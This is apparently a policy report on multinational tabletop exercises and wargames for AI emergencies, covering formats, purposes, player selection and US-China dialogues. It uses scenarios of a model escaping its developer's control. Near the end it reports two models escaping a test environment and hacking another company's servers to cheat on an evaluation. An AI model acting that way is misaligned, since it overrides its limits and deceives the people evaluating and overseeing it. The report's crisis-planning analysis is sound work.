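# Multinational tabletop exercises and crisis simulations for AI emergencies

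## What a multinational AI crisis exercise is

A multinational AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which people from several countries work through a fictional emergency caused by artificial intelligence. Participants meet in person or on a call, receive news of the emergency, and say or decide what they would do. After the exercise, someone writes a record of what went wrong.

The closest thing to a working model comes from financial regulation. The Cyber Expert Group of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, finished a cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026. According to the US Treasury, there is now a long-term strategy for holding such exercises more often and more consistently. The group's 2024 exercise simulated a large cyberattack on financial firms and market infrastructure in every G7 jurisdiction at once. According to the Banque de France, 23 authorities took part, including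 finance ministries, central banks and bank supervisors, as did some private companies.

In October 2026 the G7's finance ministers discussed AI specifically, but it is unclear how firmly they committed to holding exercises on it. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reported that they had approved exercises on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 intends to hold them, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) found no announced date. The passage of the communiqué quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* records only that ministers and central bank governors discussed the cyber risk from such models and how to strengthen their collective preparation.

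### What counts as an AI emergency

In this report, an AI emergency is a fast-moving event in which an AI system's misuse, failure or escape from control threatens serious harm and needs a government response.

Criminals might use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to break into thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies within a few days. Victims in ten countries would notice at different times, and each government would have to guess whether a foreign state was behind the attack. AI company leaders seem to have this kind of attack most in mind. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes the disaster they expect as most likely a cyberattack that could knock out banking or the internet.

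Or someone with modest training might use a model's help to make and release a pathogen. Health ministries know whom to tell about an outbreak, because the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every state, require them to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). But the treaty doesn't address which model gave the help or whether anyone else can still get the same help from it.

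A model might also end up running outside its developer's control, for instance on rented servers abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise in Washington on a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. The players had only ambiguous intelligence to go on, and then faced signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese discovery of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In a real case, the company's engineers would probably know first, and governments would depend on what the company told them.

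### The formats, and what each can test

People use the terms for these events loosely. Sellers uses "war-game" in the headline and "tabletop" drills in the line beneath it to describe the same G7 plan. Anyone paying for an exercise should ask which kind is on offer, since tabletop exercises, wargames and drills are used to answer different questions. In this report, "crisis simulation" means any tabletop exercise or wargame about an emergency.

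A **tabletop exercise** is a guided discussion in which people in assigned roles say how they would respond to an unfolding fictional emergency. In its exercise manual, WHO (2017) describes the mood as informal and low-stress, and notes that this is the only type of exercise that needs no existing response plan. That is a major advantage for AI emergencies. Peter Huang, who attended the April 2025 exercise, said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual." A tabletop can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to call the company, or that one country's police would hold as evidence the server logs that another country needs within the hour. It doesn't test whether people would do what they say, because a player can say "I would phone my counterpart" and the discussion continues without anyone checking that the number works.

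A **wargame** is a game in which opposing or separate teams make decisions that change what happens next. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires a wargame to have players who make decisions, friction that gets in their way (an adversary, scarce resources or missing information), and consequences to which they must respond. Adjudication means deciding those consequences by rules, dice or expert judgement. If one team cuts the power to a data centre, the other teams must deal with the outage in the next round. A wargame can therefore reveal how one government's sensible precaution looks like an attack to another, which may never come up in a polite discussion among colleagues.

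A wargame cannot forecast. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) warns that a game can show that something is plausible but never that it is probable, and that a single run invites false lessons. The manuals differ on whether a game can validate a plan. The US government's exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), lists validated plans among a game's outcomes, while NATO Allied Command Transformation holds that wargames are not validation tools by themselves. NATO's view seems safer for AI, because several countries will rarely have a common plan to validate, and a plan that succeeds in one session has been tested with only one group of players.

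A **drill** is a practical test of one procedure, such as reaching a foreign duty officer within an hour. It is the narrowest of the three formats and the only one with a clear pass mark, since organisers compare the result with a standard set beforehand. An overnight drill can reveal that the officer's phone number is out of service, but it can't help decide what the two officers should say once they are connected. Because a drill needs a settled procedure, two governments must agree on one before they can test it.

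Emergency planners also run larger exercises. In a functional exercise, staff work through a simulated emergency in real time, usually without moving people or equipment. A full-scale exercise includes those movements. The US doctrine lists stronger cooperative relationships among the outcomes of a functional exercise, but for a tabletop exercise it lists only a report and recommended changes to plans. These lists reflect planners' expectations rather than measurements, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that a few hours of conversation will leave officials with working contacts.

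### Half a day, step by step

Suppose officials from four countries meet from nine until one for a tabletop exercise. The details below are invented, but the order of events is typical.

The lead facilitator opens by explaining the purpose of the session, who will read the notes, and that participants will not be graded. The last point is important because, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation, some wargame players refuse to make any decision for fear of being judged for a wrong one. There is no obvious reason to expect diplomats at a tabletop exercise to be less afraid.

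Most players play their real jobs, while a few stand in for ministers or for the AI company. The exercise team, which writes the scenario and runs the exercise, speaks for everyone who is not in the room. For example, a player who wants to question the company's chief of security asks a member of the team, who answers in that role.

The facilitator hands out the first inject, a new piece of scenario information. A company in country A has told its government that a copy of its newest model has been running for two days on servers in country B, and the company does not know who started it. The facilitator asks each delegation what it would do in the next three hours and whom it would tell. Country A's lawyer wants to tell nobody until the company is certain. Country B's delegate points out that the servers are in B's territory and asks what happened during those two days. Organisers hope for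 this sort of exchange during an exercise, because the same argument in a real emergency would use up hours needed for the response.

After a break, the scenario moves to the next morning. The second inject reports that payment systems have failed in country C and that a newspaper has the story. Nobody knows whether the failures are connected to the first incident. The facilitator asks the delegations to decide whether B should shut down the data centre, which also serves a hospital network, and whether the four governments should issue a joint statement or separate ones. A careful facilitator has each delegation write down its answer before it hears the others.

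The debriefing, which emergency planners call a hot wash, starts straight after play, while memories are fresh. Players describe where they got stuck, and evaluators, who have watched without playing, add what they saw. Some weeks later the organisers circulate an after-action report on what players did, what went wrong and what should change. WHO recommends an accompanying action plan that sets deadlines and names the officers responsible.

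Nobody in this example has touched a telephone, and four hours have stood in for more than a day.

### Who is in the room

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 2 talks are between private experts such as academics and former officials, and Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and private experts. The same labels are used for exercises. Serving officials can take results straight back to their ministries, but they may be wary of saying anything that sounds like a commitment. Private experts are free to speculate about what their government would do, though their guesses may be wrong.

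A **joint exercise** brings together officials or experts from several countries. In a **parallel exercise**, each country plays the same scenario separately, and the organisers compare the results. This lets each government keep its procedures and any embarrassing mistakes private, while the comparison can still show, for example, that one government would have informed the public on the first day and another on the fifth. But the players do not meet their foreign counterparts, so they do not gain contacts they could call in a real emergency.

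An exercise is multinational when people from another country take part, or at least play the same scenario at home. Having participants play foreign roles is not enough. At the April 2025 exercise, for example, participants played the CIA, the State Department and the People's Republic of China, among others. Someone in Washington who plays China may learn a fair amount about how people in Washington imagine the Chinese government, but not necessarily how that government would act.

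### Standing habits and agreements made in haste

Organisers hope that exercises will help with confidence-building measures and incident channels. A **confidence-building measure** is a standing practice, such as notification or regular meetings, by which states make their conduct more predictable to each other. For example, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the states of the two Cold War blocs agreed to give three weeks' notice of army manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. An **incident channel**, an agreed route by which one government can quickly warn or question another about an AI incident, would be a similar measure.

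A **crisis agreement** is an understanding that states reach within hours to weeks because of an emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union made one in October 1962, when the Soviets agreed to remove their missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade and a private assurance about American missiles in Turkey.

A confidence-building measure takes months or years to negotiate and then lasts indefinitely. Mid-level officials can run it once their governments have approved it, and its content is modest and general, covering who notifies whom, about what, and how soon. A crisis agreement needs someone who can commit the state immediately, usually a head of government or a person with direct access to one. Its terms are specific and painful. For example, one side might switch off a particular data centre while the other holds back from retaliating until Friday. Each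 kind of agreement can lead to the other, as when Washington and Moscow set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

Agreements made in a crisis may matter more for AI than their rarity suggests. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. If that is right, tired people will negotiate some of the most important terms in a few days, relying on whatever preparation they did beforehand.

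### From map tables to AI labs

The modern wargame began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for manoeuvring troops on a map. The chief of the Prussian general staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced the game to the army. Other countries then copied it. In 1905 the British Major General Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. Planners had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the result with new mobilisation plans and joint planning with Belgium. It also credits the game with the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had signed the year before. Later claims about what exercises achieve could easily make the same mistake of crediting an exercise with something good that happened around the same time.

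During the Cold War, officials played through nuclear crises as well, and governments seldom released the findings. Public health officials later adopted the method. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, WHO and others used exercises to test whether countries without cases could handle an imported one. American pandemic games such as Clade X (2018) and Event 201 (2019) followed. General Carsten Breuer, who led the German federal government's COVID crisis team, recalls in the Bundeswehr's handbook that the team used the Prussian military method to think through the next wave of infections.

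Since about 2023, organizers have used the same tools for AI. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI alone counts hundreds of simulations, with international partners among the players. AI companies also hold their own. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) describes leading labs preparing for a political revolt against their products.

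There are plenty of games, but it is much less clear what lasting effects they have on the officials who play them. Players from different countries might come away with shared expectations, so that each can roughly predict what the other's government would do first. They might also gain working contacts who will answer a call and have something useful to say. Both would plainly help a notification system run by mid-level staff. It is harder to say whether they would still matter once presidents and prime ministers took over the negotiation. Two questions therefore remain open: whether playing a crisis together gives officials these expectations and contacts, and whether they help with both regular confidence-building and an agreement reached in haste.

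## Deciding what the exercise is for

An exercise meant to give officials shared expectations and working contacts needs a different design from one meant to find gaps in a plan. Sponsors tend to ask for both, among other things. Whoever commissions the exercise should settle its purpose before anyone writes a scenario, because the purpose determines the guest list and the secrecy rules.

### Five purposes

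To test a plan, organisers need the people responsible for its steps and a scenario that puts pressure on each step in turn. Evaluators follow the plan and mark where the players depart from it. In June 2024 an arm of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, hosted officials and companies at Microsoft's offices in Virginia for a simulated attack involving AI. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), participants said that an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook from a typical hack. Organisers of a multinational test should first check that every country has a playbook. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found that Chinese regulations already required incident reporting, but that emergency preparedness remained underdeveloped. A joint test with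 China at that point could have covered incident reporting but little else.

Training assumes that someone already knows a good answer, and it teaches that answer through repetition. Before the Second World War, the US Naval War College gamed a Pacific war with Japan so thoroughly that, as the Hoover Institution recounts, Admiral Chester Nimitz later said only kamikaze attacks had surprised him. Public policy schools use simulations in a similar way to teach skills such as crisis negotiation, according to World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*. In training, an instructor stops play to correct mistakes, whereas an evaluator testing a plan has to let them play out.

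An exercise that explores an unknown problem needs many short runs with different people, since one group's odd decision may reflect only that group. Organisers don't grade the players, because no one knows the right answer. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs across nine crisis scenarios about AGI. Each run lasted two hours and had about 13 players on average, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already done so and wants the US government's help. Across six runs of that scenario, players repeatedly needed a credible way to verify technical claims.

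An exercise meant to build trust between states needs a gentler design. Participants in a workshop reported in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggested emergency-response tabletop games as one way for states to compare their views of the risks. The games might also reassure states that confidence-building measures would not weaken any one state's security. A suitable scenario would have no winner and would give the delegations a shared problem, such as a criminal gang that attacks hospitals in all their countries. According to *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* (2017), designers who study escalation build games in which a crisis can get worse, while those who study crisis response may care more about how countries find common ground. A sponsor who wants to build trust but hires a team used to escalation games may get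 a game in which the delegations attack each other.

An exercise meant to persuade an audience needs a story that outsiders can follow. In 2010, former senior American officials played cabinet members facing a cyberattack in Cyber ShockWave, which CNN broadcast. Sean Lawson's *The Day After 2* (2026) places it in a long line of fictional cyber disasters going back to the 1990s. Well-known participants help such a production, and so does an attack they can't stop.

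Some of these purposes conflict. A good test shows what failed and which offices were responsible, and few governments will want a foreign delegation to see that. Officials also stop admitting what they don't know when they have an audience. Other purposes are compatible. Officials who train together every year may come to trust each other, and a government that has a year rather than a day can explore a problem, write a plan and then test it.

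A commissioner who is unsure what the sponsor wants can ask which result would change the sponsor's mind. If none would, the exercise is for persuasion, even if the invitation describes it differently.

### Why playing together might help, premise by premise

The case for joint exercises as crisis preparation is a chain of five premises, and each can fail in its own way.

1. The right people take part. In a real emergency the decisions may fall to a chief of staff and two ministers who have never heard of the exercise. Even when the right offices send someone, the individual matters. In RAND's Cold War games of the 1950s, mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and social scientists held back, as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts. Foreign guests who had played against only one of those groups would have gone home with a strange idea of Washington.

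2. The players come to predict each other better. They may instead recite official policy all day, or bluff. They may also leave more confident and no more accurate, since a vivid afternoon with one friendly counterpart can feel like knowledge of a whole government.

3. The knowledge reaches their governments and lasts. Somebody has to write down that the other side's ministry waits for its lawyers, and somebody else has to read it. Secrecy rules can stop the report, and so can embarrassment. Then the diplomats change posts, or an election replaces the whole team.

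4. The real crisis resembles the played one. The doubt is an old one: Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, were already comparing escalation in RAND's games with escalation in real crises. Lawson offers an awkward case. A RAND study of 1996 featured devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours, but in the actual war with Iran, he observes, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Still, the resemblance need not extend to the technology. An official who has learned which foreign ministry really makes the decisions can use that in an emergency that nobody imagined.

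5. Officials can use the knowledge under time pressure. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Among the explanations in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* is one researcher's view that the impulse in the Chinese system is to avoid blame for a mistake. A contact who would gladly pick up the phone may have orders, or good reasons, not to.

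A chain like this is weaker than it looks because all five premises have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is invented, and the premises are surely not independent, because a government that sends senior people is also more likely to read their reports. But the chain helps an organiser decide where to put effort. For instance, a checked phone list remains useful after staff change, so it supports the third premise even after the players have forgotten each other.

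The argument also depends on the assumption that officials who predict each other better will cooperate better. Someone who learns that a rival government needs two days to shut down a data centre can use that to write a realistic deadline, but also to work out how long an attack could run.

### Focal points

Shared expectations may also help people coordinate when they want the same thing but can't talk. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the example of a man and his wife who lose each other in a department store. Each has to go where they expect the other to go, knowing that the other is doing the same. That may not be where either would like to wait. Thomas Schelling, an economist, called such a place a focal point, meaning an outcome that people settle on because each expects the other to.

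He tried such puzzles on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When he asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York if no place or time had been arranged, more than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

People can do this even when their interests clash. In one puzzle, two commanders who could not communicate each drew the line that their troops would occupy. Both wanted territory but hoped to avoid a fight. Most respondents drew the line along the river, and the 15 who did not produced 14 different lines. In another puzzle, one person had lost $16 and another had found it, and both would forfeit the money if their written claims added up to more than $16. A mediator with no power over either of them suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 respondents followed the suggestion.

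Schelling argued that focal points still matter when the parties can talk, as governments in a crisis usually can, though some critics think they don't. In most negotiations there is a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal, and each side knows that the other might give way within it. They stop where neither expects the other to retreat any further, which is often a conspicuous point such as an even split or the terms used last time. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but after a move to 49 the other side will expect more concessions.

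Later evidence is mixed. In a bargaining experiment that the American Economic Association describes, many pairs held out until just before a 90-second deadline. But in one lopsided layout, the player with a purely psychological advantage earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches.

A played scenario might create a focal point. Suppose that officials from two rival governments work through a model's escape and settle on a 72-hour halt to all new training runs. If a model really does escape a year later, the governments could argue for days about how long a halt should last and what it should cover, but they already have one answer, and each knows that the other knows it. Schelling thought that precedent influenced bargaining far more than its logic or legal force could explain. The people who answered his puzzles were not running countries, so applying his idea to an AI emergency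 is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Schelling's examples also suggest how to write the terms. "No gas" was a limit that both sides could recognise in the Second World War, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. By the same logic, two governments should find it easier to converge on a complete halt than on a 40 per cent cut. Extra detail makes convergence harder. When Schelling asked two people with different incomes to share a tax bill, most respondents split it in proportion to income. After he added family size and spending habits, most chose equal shares. So a realistically detailed scenario may help participants explore a problem but make them less likely to come away with one memorable answer.

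For any of this to work, decision-makers must know the terms and know that their counterparts know them too. A strictly secret exercise might give that knowledge to thirty people, none of them a minister. A focal point can also be unfair. In Schelling's example, two parachutists must find each other using only a map, and whoever lands closer to the obvious meeting place has the shorter walk. A poor answer chosen by tired players could persist as stubbornly as a good one.

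### Routine cooperation and agreements in a hurry

Regular confidence-building needs repetition, low stakes and reciprocity. Schelling gives the example of two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, but if they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. He recommends minor bargains as "practice" for a major one, partly because a record of successful deals protects whoever proposes the next one from looking overeager. For AI, this would mean a modest exercise every year between the same offices, with each side hosting in turn and disclosing about as much as the other.

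A crisis agreement needs someone who can commit the state, and it needs wording that lawyers have already reviewed, because few people draft well in the middle of the night. Both must be available within hours.

The two overlap in their practical arrangements. Schelling listed what adversaries should settle before a war: who sends and receives messages, on what authority, with what equipment, through which intermediaries, and who takes over if those people or machines are gone. He worried that twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could reduce the chances of keeping a nuclear war limited. The same list would work for an ordinary notification scheme, and officials who exchange routine notices every month will discover a dead phone number long before an emergency.

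These purposes call for participants of different ranks. Mid-level officials can meet every year but can't promise much, while a national security adviser can promise a good deal but may come only once. When someone that senior takes part, every remark sounds like policy, so the exercise is no longer low-stakes.

Getting delegations to be candid is harder. To draft a workable shutdown clause, each delegation has to say how quickly it could shut a system down, and some may have to admit that their government has no legal power to enter the building where it runs. Knowing this in a crisis would keep everyone from setting a deadline that nobody could meet, but in an ordinary year a rival could exploit it. Reciprocal disclosure does little to reassure the side with more to hide. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* notes that states are reluctant to reveal the full scope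 of their military capabilities even when they have agreed to verification.

Drafting terms in advance also causes a dispute that routine meetings can avoid. Schelling pointed out that a party who expects to do well without communication has a motive to refuse any arrangement beforehand. A government confident that its rival would back down first has little reason to draft fair terms now.

Organisers can ease these conflicts by using invented capabilities in the regular series and leaving real figures to smaller talks between people allowed to share them. Each government can also look for its own weaknesses at home before it joins a multinational exercise.

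### Rehearsing the day after

Persuasion needs separate discussion because sponsors seldom admit that it is one of their purposes. A recent example is AI companies' preparations for a political revolt after a catastrophe. Curi (2026) broke the story in October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, which named Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

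The planners assumed that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly and would struggle, because Congress might lack the expertise, the economy depends heavily on AI construction, and anyone can already download capable models. Most of the effort goes into educating members of Congress. Curi writes that the executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the laws that Washington will turn to after the first disaster. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios "not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment. Both labs and more than 100 other firms had already signed an open letter in August warning of a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported.

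Briefings and news stories based on a private game can persuade people who never saw it. Lawson objects to this. He sees a familiar story from thirty years of American cybersecurity policy, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after a disaster unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it. Lawson likens the exercises to content marketing aimed at Congress. His earlier essay *Beyond Cyber-Doom* used military history and disaster sociology to argue that such scenarios are unrealistic. They may also do harm. Lawson's *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026) argues that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamic extremist terrorism in the late 1990s. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm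 than good* (2024) adds that such language helps adversaries like Russia, whose information operations aim to make Western countries look vulnerable.

Planning for an aftermath requires only that a disaster is possible, and by October 2026 the companies also had a real incident to draw on. Raw Story recounts that in July two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. According to the sources in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, and OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. The expectation of a serious attack is not confined to people with a product to sell. In February, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) reported that former officials and leading cyber experts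 agreed that a major AI-enabled attack was coming.

That answers the charge of fantasy better than the charge of self-interest. The Hugging Face breach didn't cut off anyone's water, and in the week of the Axios story OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for a quick rollout of the model that had done the hacking. Lawson grants that contingency planning is important. His strongest point is about evidence, and he is right, because people can write a frightening scenario about a threat of any size.

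Alarm also probably won't persuade people who weren't already worried. Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, surveyed a panel immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. People who already found cyberattacks threatening became more afraid, while those who had thought them harmless became surer of that. Legislators watching a fictional attack may react differently, but a sponsor shouldn't count on persuading sceptics.

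In a multinational exercise, a hidden aim to persuade can also ruin the trust the organisers hope to build. Foreign officials who suspect that the host wrote the disaster scenario to promote a law or sell a product will keep their real views to themselves. Organisers who want to persuade should say so on the invitation, along with who paid for the exercise and who wrote the scenario. They should also give players a real chance of preventing the disaster, because otherwise nobody can learn from the result which preparations are worth funding.

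## Choosing the players

Organisers first choose which countries to invite. Then they decide what sort of people to ask each country to send, and whether to include AI companies. An exercise meant to build trust between rivals needs those rivals to take part, unless there is a good reason to proceed without them. Poor choices are hard to fix on the day, because even a facilitator skilled enough to rescue a dull scenario can't make up for a missing government.

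### Which countries

| Players | What organisers gain | What they lose | How a wrong choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | Candour about secret plans and missing legal powers | Any evidence of how foreigners would react | The agreed response is "ask our partners", and nobody knows which office to ask |
| Allies | Players who would have to work together anyway, and who often have rules for sharing secrets | The rival's own reading of events | Everyone agrees by lunchtime, mostly about what the absent rival would do |
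| Rivals in parallel | A comparison that spares each side embarrassment | Contact between the players | Nobody can compare the two reports, because each side changed the scenario |
| Rivals together | Direct evidence of how the other side reads an accident | Candour, and months of negotiation over the invitation | Delegations recite official positions, or one of them only takes notes |

Allies may be the wrong players for an AI emergency exercise, even though they are the easiest to choose. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, so a serious incident could well involve a company or data centre in one of them. A game among five European governments would include neither, so someone else would have to play their roles.

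A game about a different kind of crisis shows the difficulty. In April 2025 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, gathered about 40 participants and observers in Singapore for two days. In the scenario, China had blockaded Taiwan, and Southeast Asian countries had to evacuate as many as a million of their citizens. According to the Taipei Times, the players worked from the known positions of at least nine governments. Some tried to get the regional bloc, ASEAN, to act together, while others asked mock American, Chinese and Japanese delegates for safe corridors. They made no progress until the Singaporean side offered an airlift at the last minute. The game ended before anyone discussed in detail how Singapore had persuaded China to let the evacuees through.

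The players had learned how far their region depends on Singapore's access to Taiwan, where Singapore's forces have trained since 1975, but almost nothing about China. A stand-in who works from a government's known positions can only repeat what people already know. Beijing might well have agreed to the airlift. Ngeow Chow Bing of the University of Malaya had argued before the game that China wants Southeast Asian states to stay neutral, and so has a reason to let their citizens leave. The game didn't test that argument.

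An AI exercise would have the same weakness if resolving the crisis required someone playing a Chinese official to confirm that a laboratory had switched off its model. Organisers who must use stand-ins should mark every point where the outcome depended on one. They could also run the scenario twice, with the absent government played each time by people who hold a different view of it.

### Green-Land and Blue-Land

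When a rival country is willing to take part, the other players don't have to guess how it would act. American and Chinese experts with close ties to their governments have met unofficially for years, and they began discussing AI around 2018. In 2024, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* described how they had used role-play. The article relies on two Americans. Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other, a former senior US official, described the exercise anonymously.

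According to this official, the Chinese side liked to begin with broad principles, and the Americans wanted to show that principles alone wouldn't help two militaries after a real accident. So the players represented two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the scenario, one country's autonomous weapon hits an aircraft and kills a pilot from the other. The first country then has to prove that an algorithm went wrong and that it never meant to attack.

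The players soon realized that when relations are as tense as those between the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side" if it says an incident was an accident. The victim's government will assume it was deliberate. The only solution the players found was to do an immense amount of work beforehand on safety standards and on making the technology transparent, so that evidence already exists if an accident happens.

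This result weakens the case for relying on incident channels. A hotline can relay the message "it was an accident" in a minute, but the recipient still needs a reason to believe it.

The two sides also argued during the talks about acceptable error rates. A Chinese official said that weapons needed a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was really all right. The official said it was, and asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The former US official thought this might have been a joke, but called the exchange "pretty contentious". It is unclear what the 75 per cent measured; it could have been the share of tests passed or the share of attacks that go as intended, which are very different standards. Shanahan recalls that on other subjects the two sides talked past each other until they wrote down their definitions.

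Neither government would let the other lead an investigation into its military, so the experts began drafting standards for what should happen after an accident. Each side needed some assurance that the other would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The Americans went to Thailand in May 2024 hoping to finish the text. The result was probably CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed that December.

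Results reached officials informally. The American team met Pentagon staff from the policy and emerging-technology offices before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards. Former officials also briefed old colleagues "over a beer". One participant could say of the Chinese side only that "you hope the same thing happens". The same participant doubted that AI would have been on the agenda of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023 without Track 2 talks. That may be right, but people tend to think well of meetings they have given their own time to.

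This account comes entirely from Americans, including the claim that the exercise was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". No Chinese player seems to have described the exercise in public, and a Chinese account might instead emphasize what the Americans learned.

The closest Chinese record is of a different event. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) describes a Munich meeting of nearly 40 people, held by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. After sessions on terminology and on ranking risks, the participants played through a scenario about AI in military command and decision-making, which a Brookings scholar chaired. The account doesn't describe any moves or disagreements, only closing remarks about deeper mutual understanding. It does show that a leading Chinese institute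 is willing to say publicly that its experts have played through an AI scenario with Americans.

The order of the sessions may be worth copying. In Munich the two sides compared more than 20 terms before they began to play. Tsinghua CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026), a progress report in Chinese, describes a similar order in Tsinghua's talks with European experts, which ran over four rounds in 2024 and 2025. Participants first classified risks, then worked through scenario-based case studies, and finally proposed confidence-building measures.

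### Together or in parallel

In *Beyond the AI Race*, published in May 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, proposed more "joint or parallel scenario exercises" between the two countries, above all on system failure and misinterpretation. She worries about the Green-Land problem from Beijing's side, where a malfunction could look like a coordinated attack and AI systems act so fast that governments have little time to tell the difference. She considers sweeping agreements unrealistic while trust is so low. Exercises are among the smaller steps she suggests, along with technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents. These steps might help experts on each side get to know each other.

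Xiao doesn't choose between joint and parallel play, and the better choice seems to depend on who is playing. Joint exercises are feasible for private experts, who have already held them. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Tsinghua series continued through a pandemic and two American administrations because the teams met regularly, in neutral countries and without publicity.

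Serving officials are a harder case. The US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years after May 2024. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to keep talking, but playing out a crisis requires much more than talking. Chinese experts have also set conditions. Sun Chenghao, writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), advises against rushing into substantive military dialogue and sees much more room in civilian matters. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity and warns that China won't accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that Washington alone has defined (translated by aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).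 By that standard, a scenario written only by Washington would probably be unacceptable.

Parallel play avoids some of these obstacles because officials don't have to be seen in a room with the other side. The method works well enough among friendly countries that RAND used one scenario in three European sessions, according to its *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. But if the countries were rivals, each could make its results look better before sharing them, and the other couldn't check.

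Parallel play also fits Xiao's subject badly, because studying misinterpretation requires one side to misread something the other side actually wrote. The exercise team could instead have one country play the weapon's owner and the other play the victim. The owner's team would draft its explanation at home, and the victim's team would receive the text a day later and say whether it believed the explanation.

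For officials, then, the easier first step seems to be a parallel exercise with a civilian scenario that both sides have written, while private experts keep playing together. Neither is certain to last. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks about shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. A one-off exercise with a broad theme meets none of these conditions.

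### What a rival learns by playing

Critics object that a joint exercise lets a rival's intelligence service take part. The anonymous official told DefenseScoop that every meeting in the Track 2 talks surely included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans. "That's okay. We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that an intelligence report would get it to Beijing faster. Shanahan, another American in the talks, said he understood the pessimists and walked into every meeting with his "eyes wide open".

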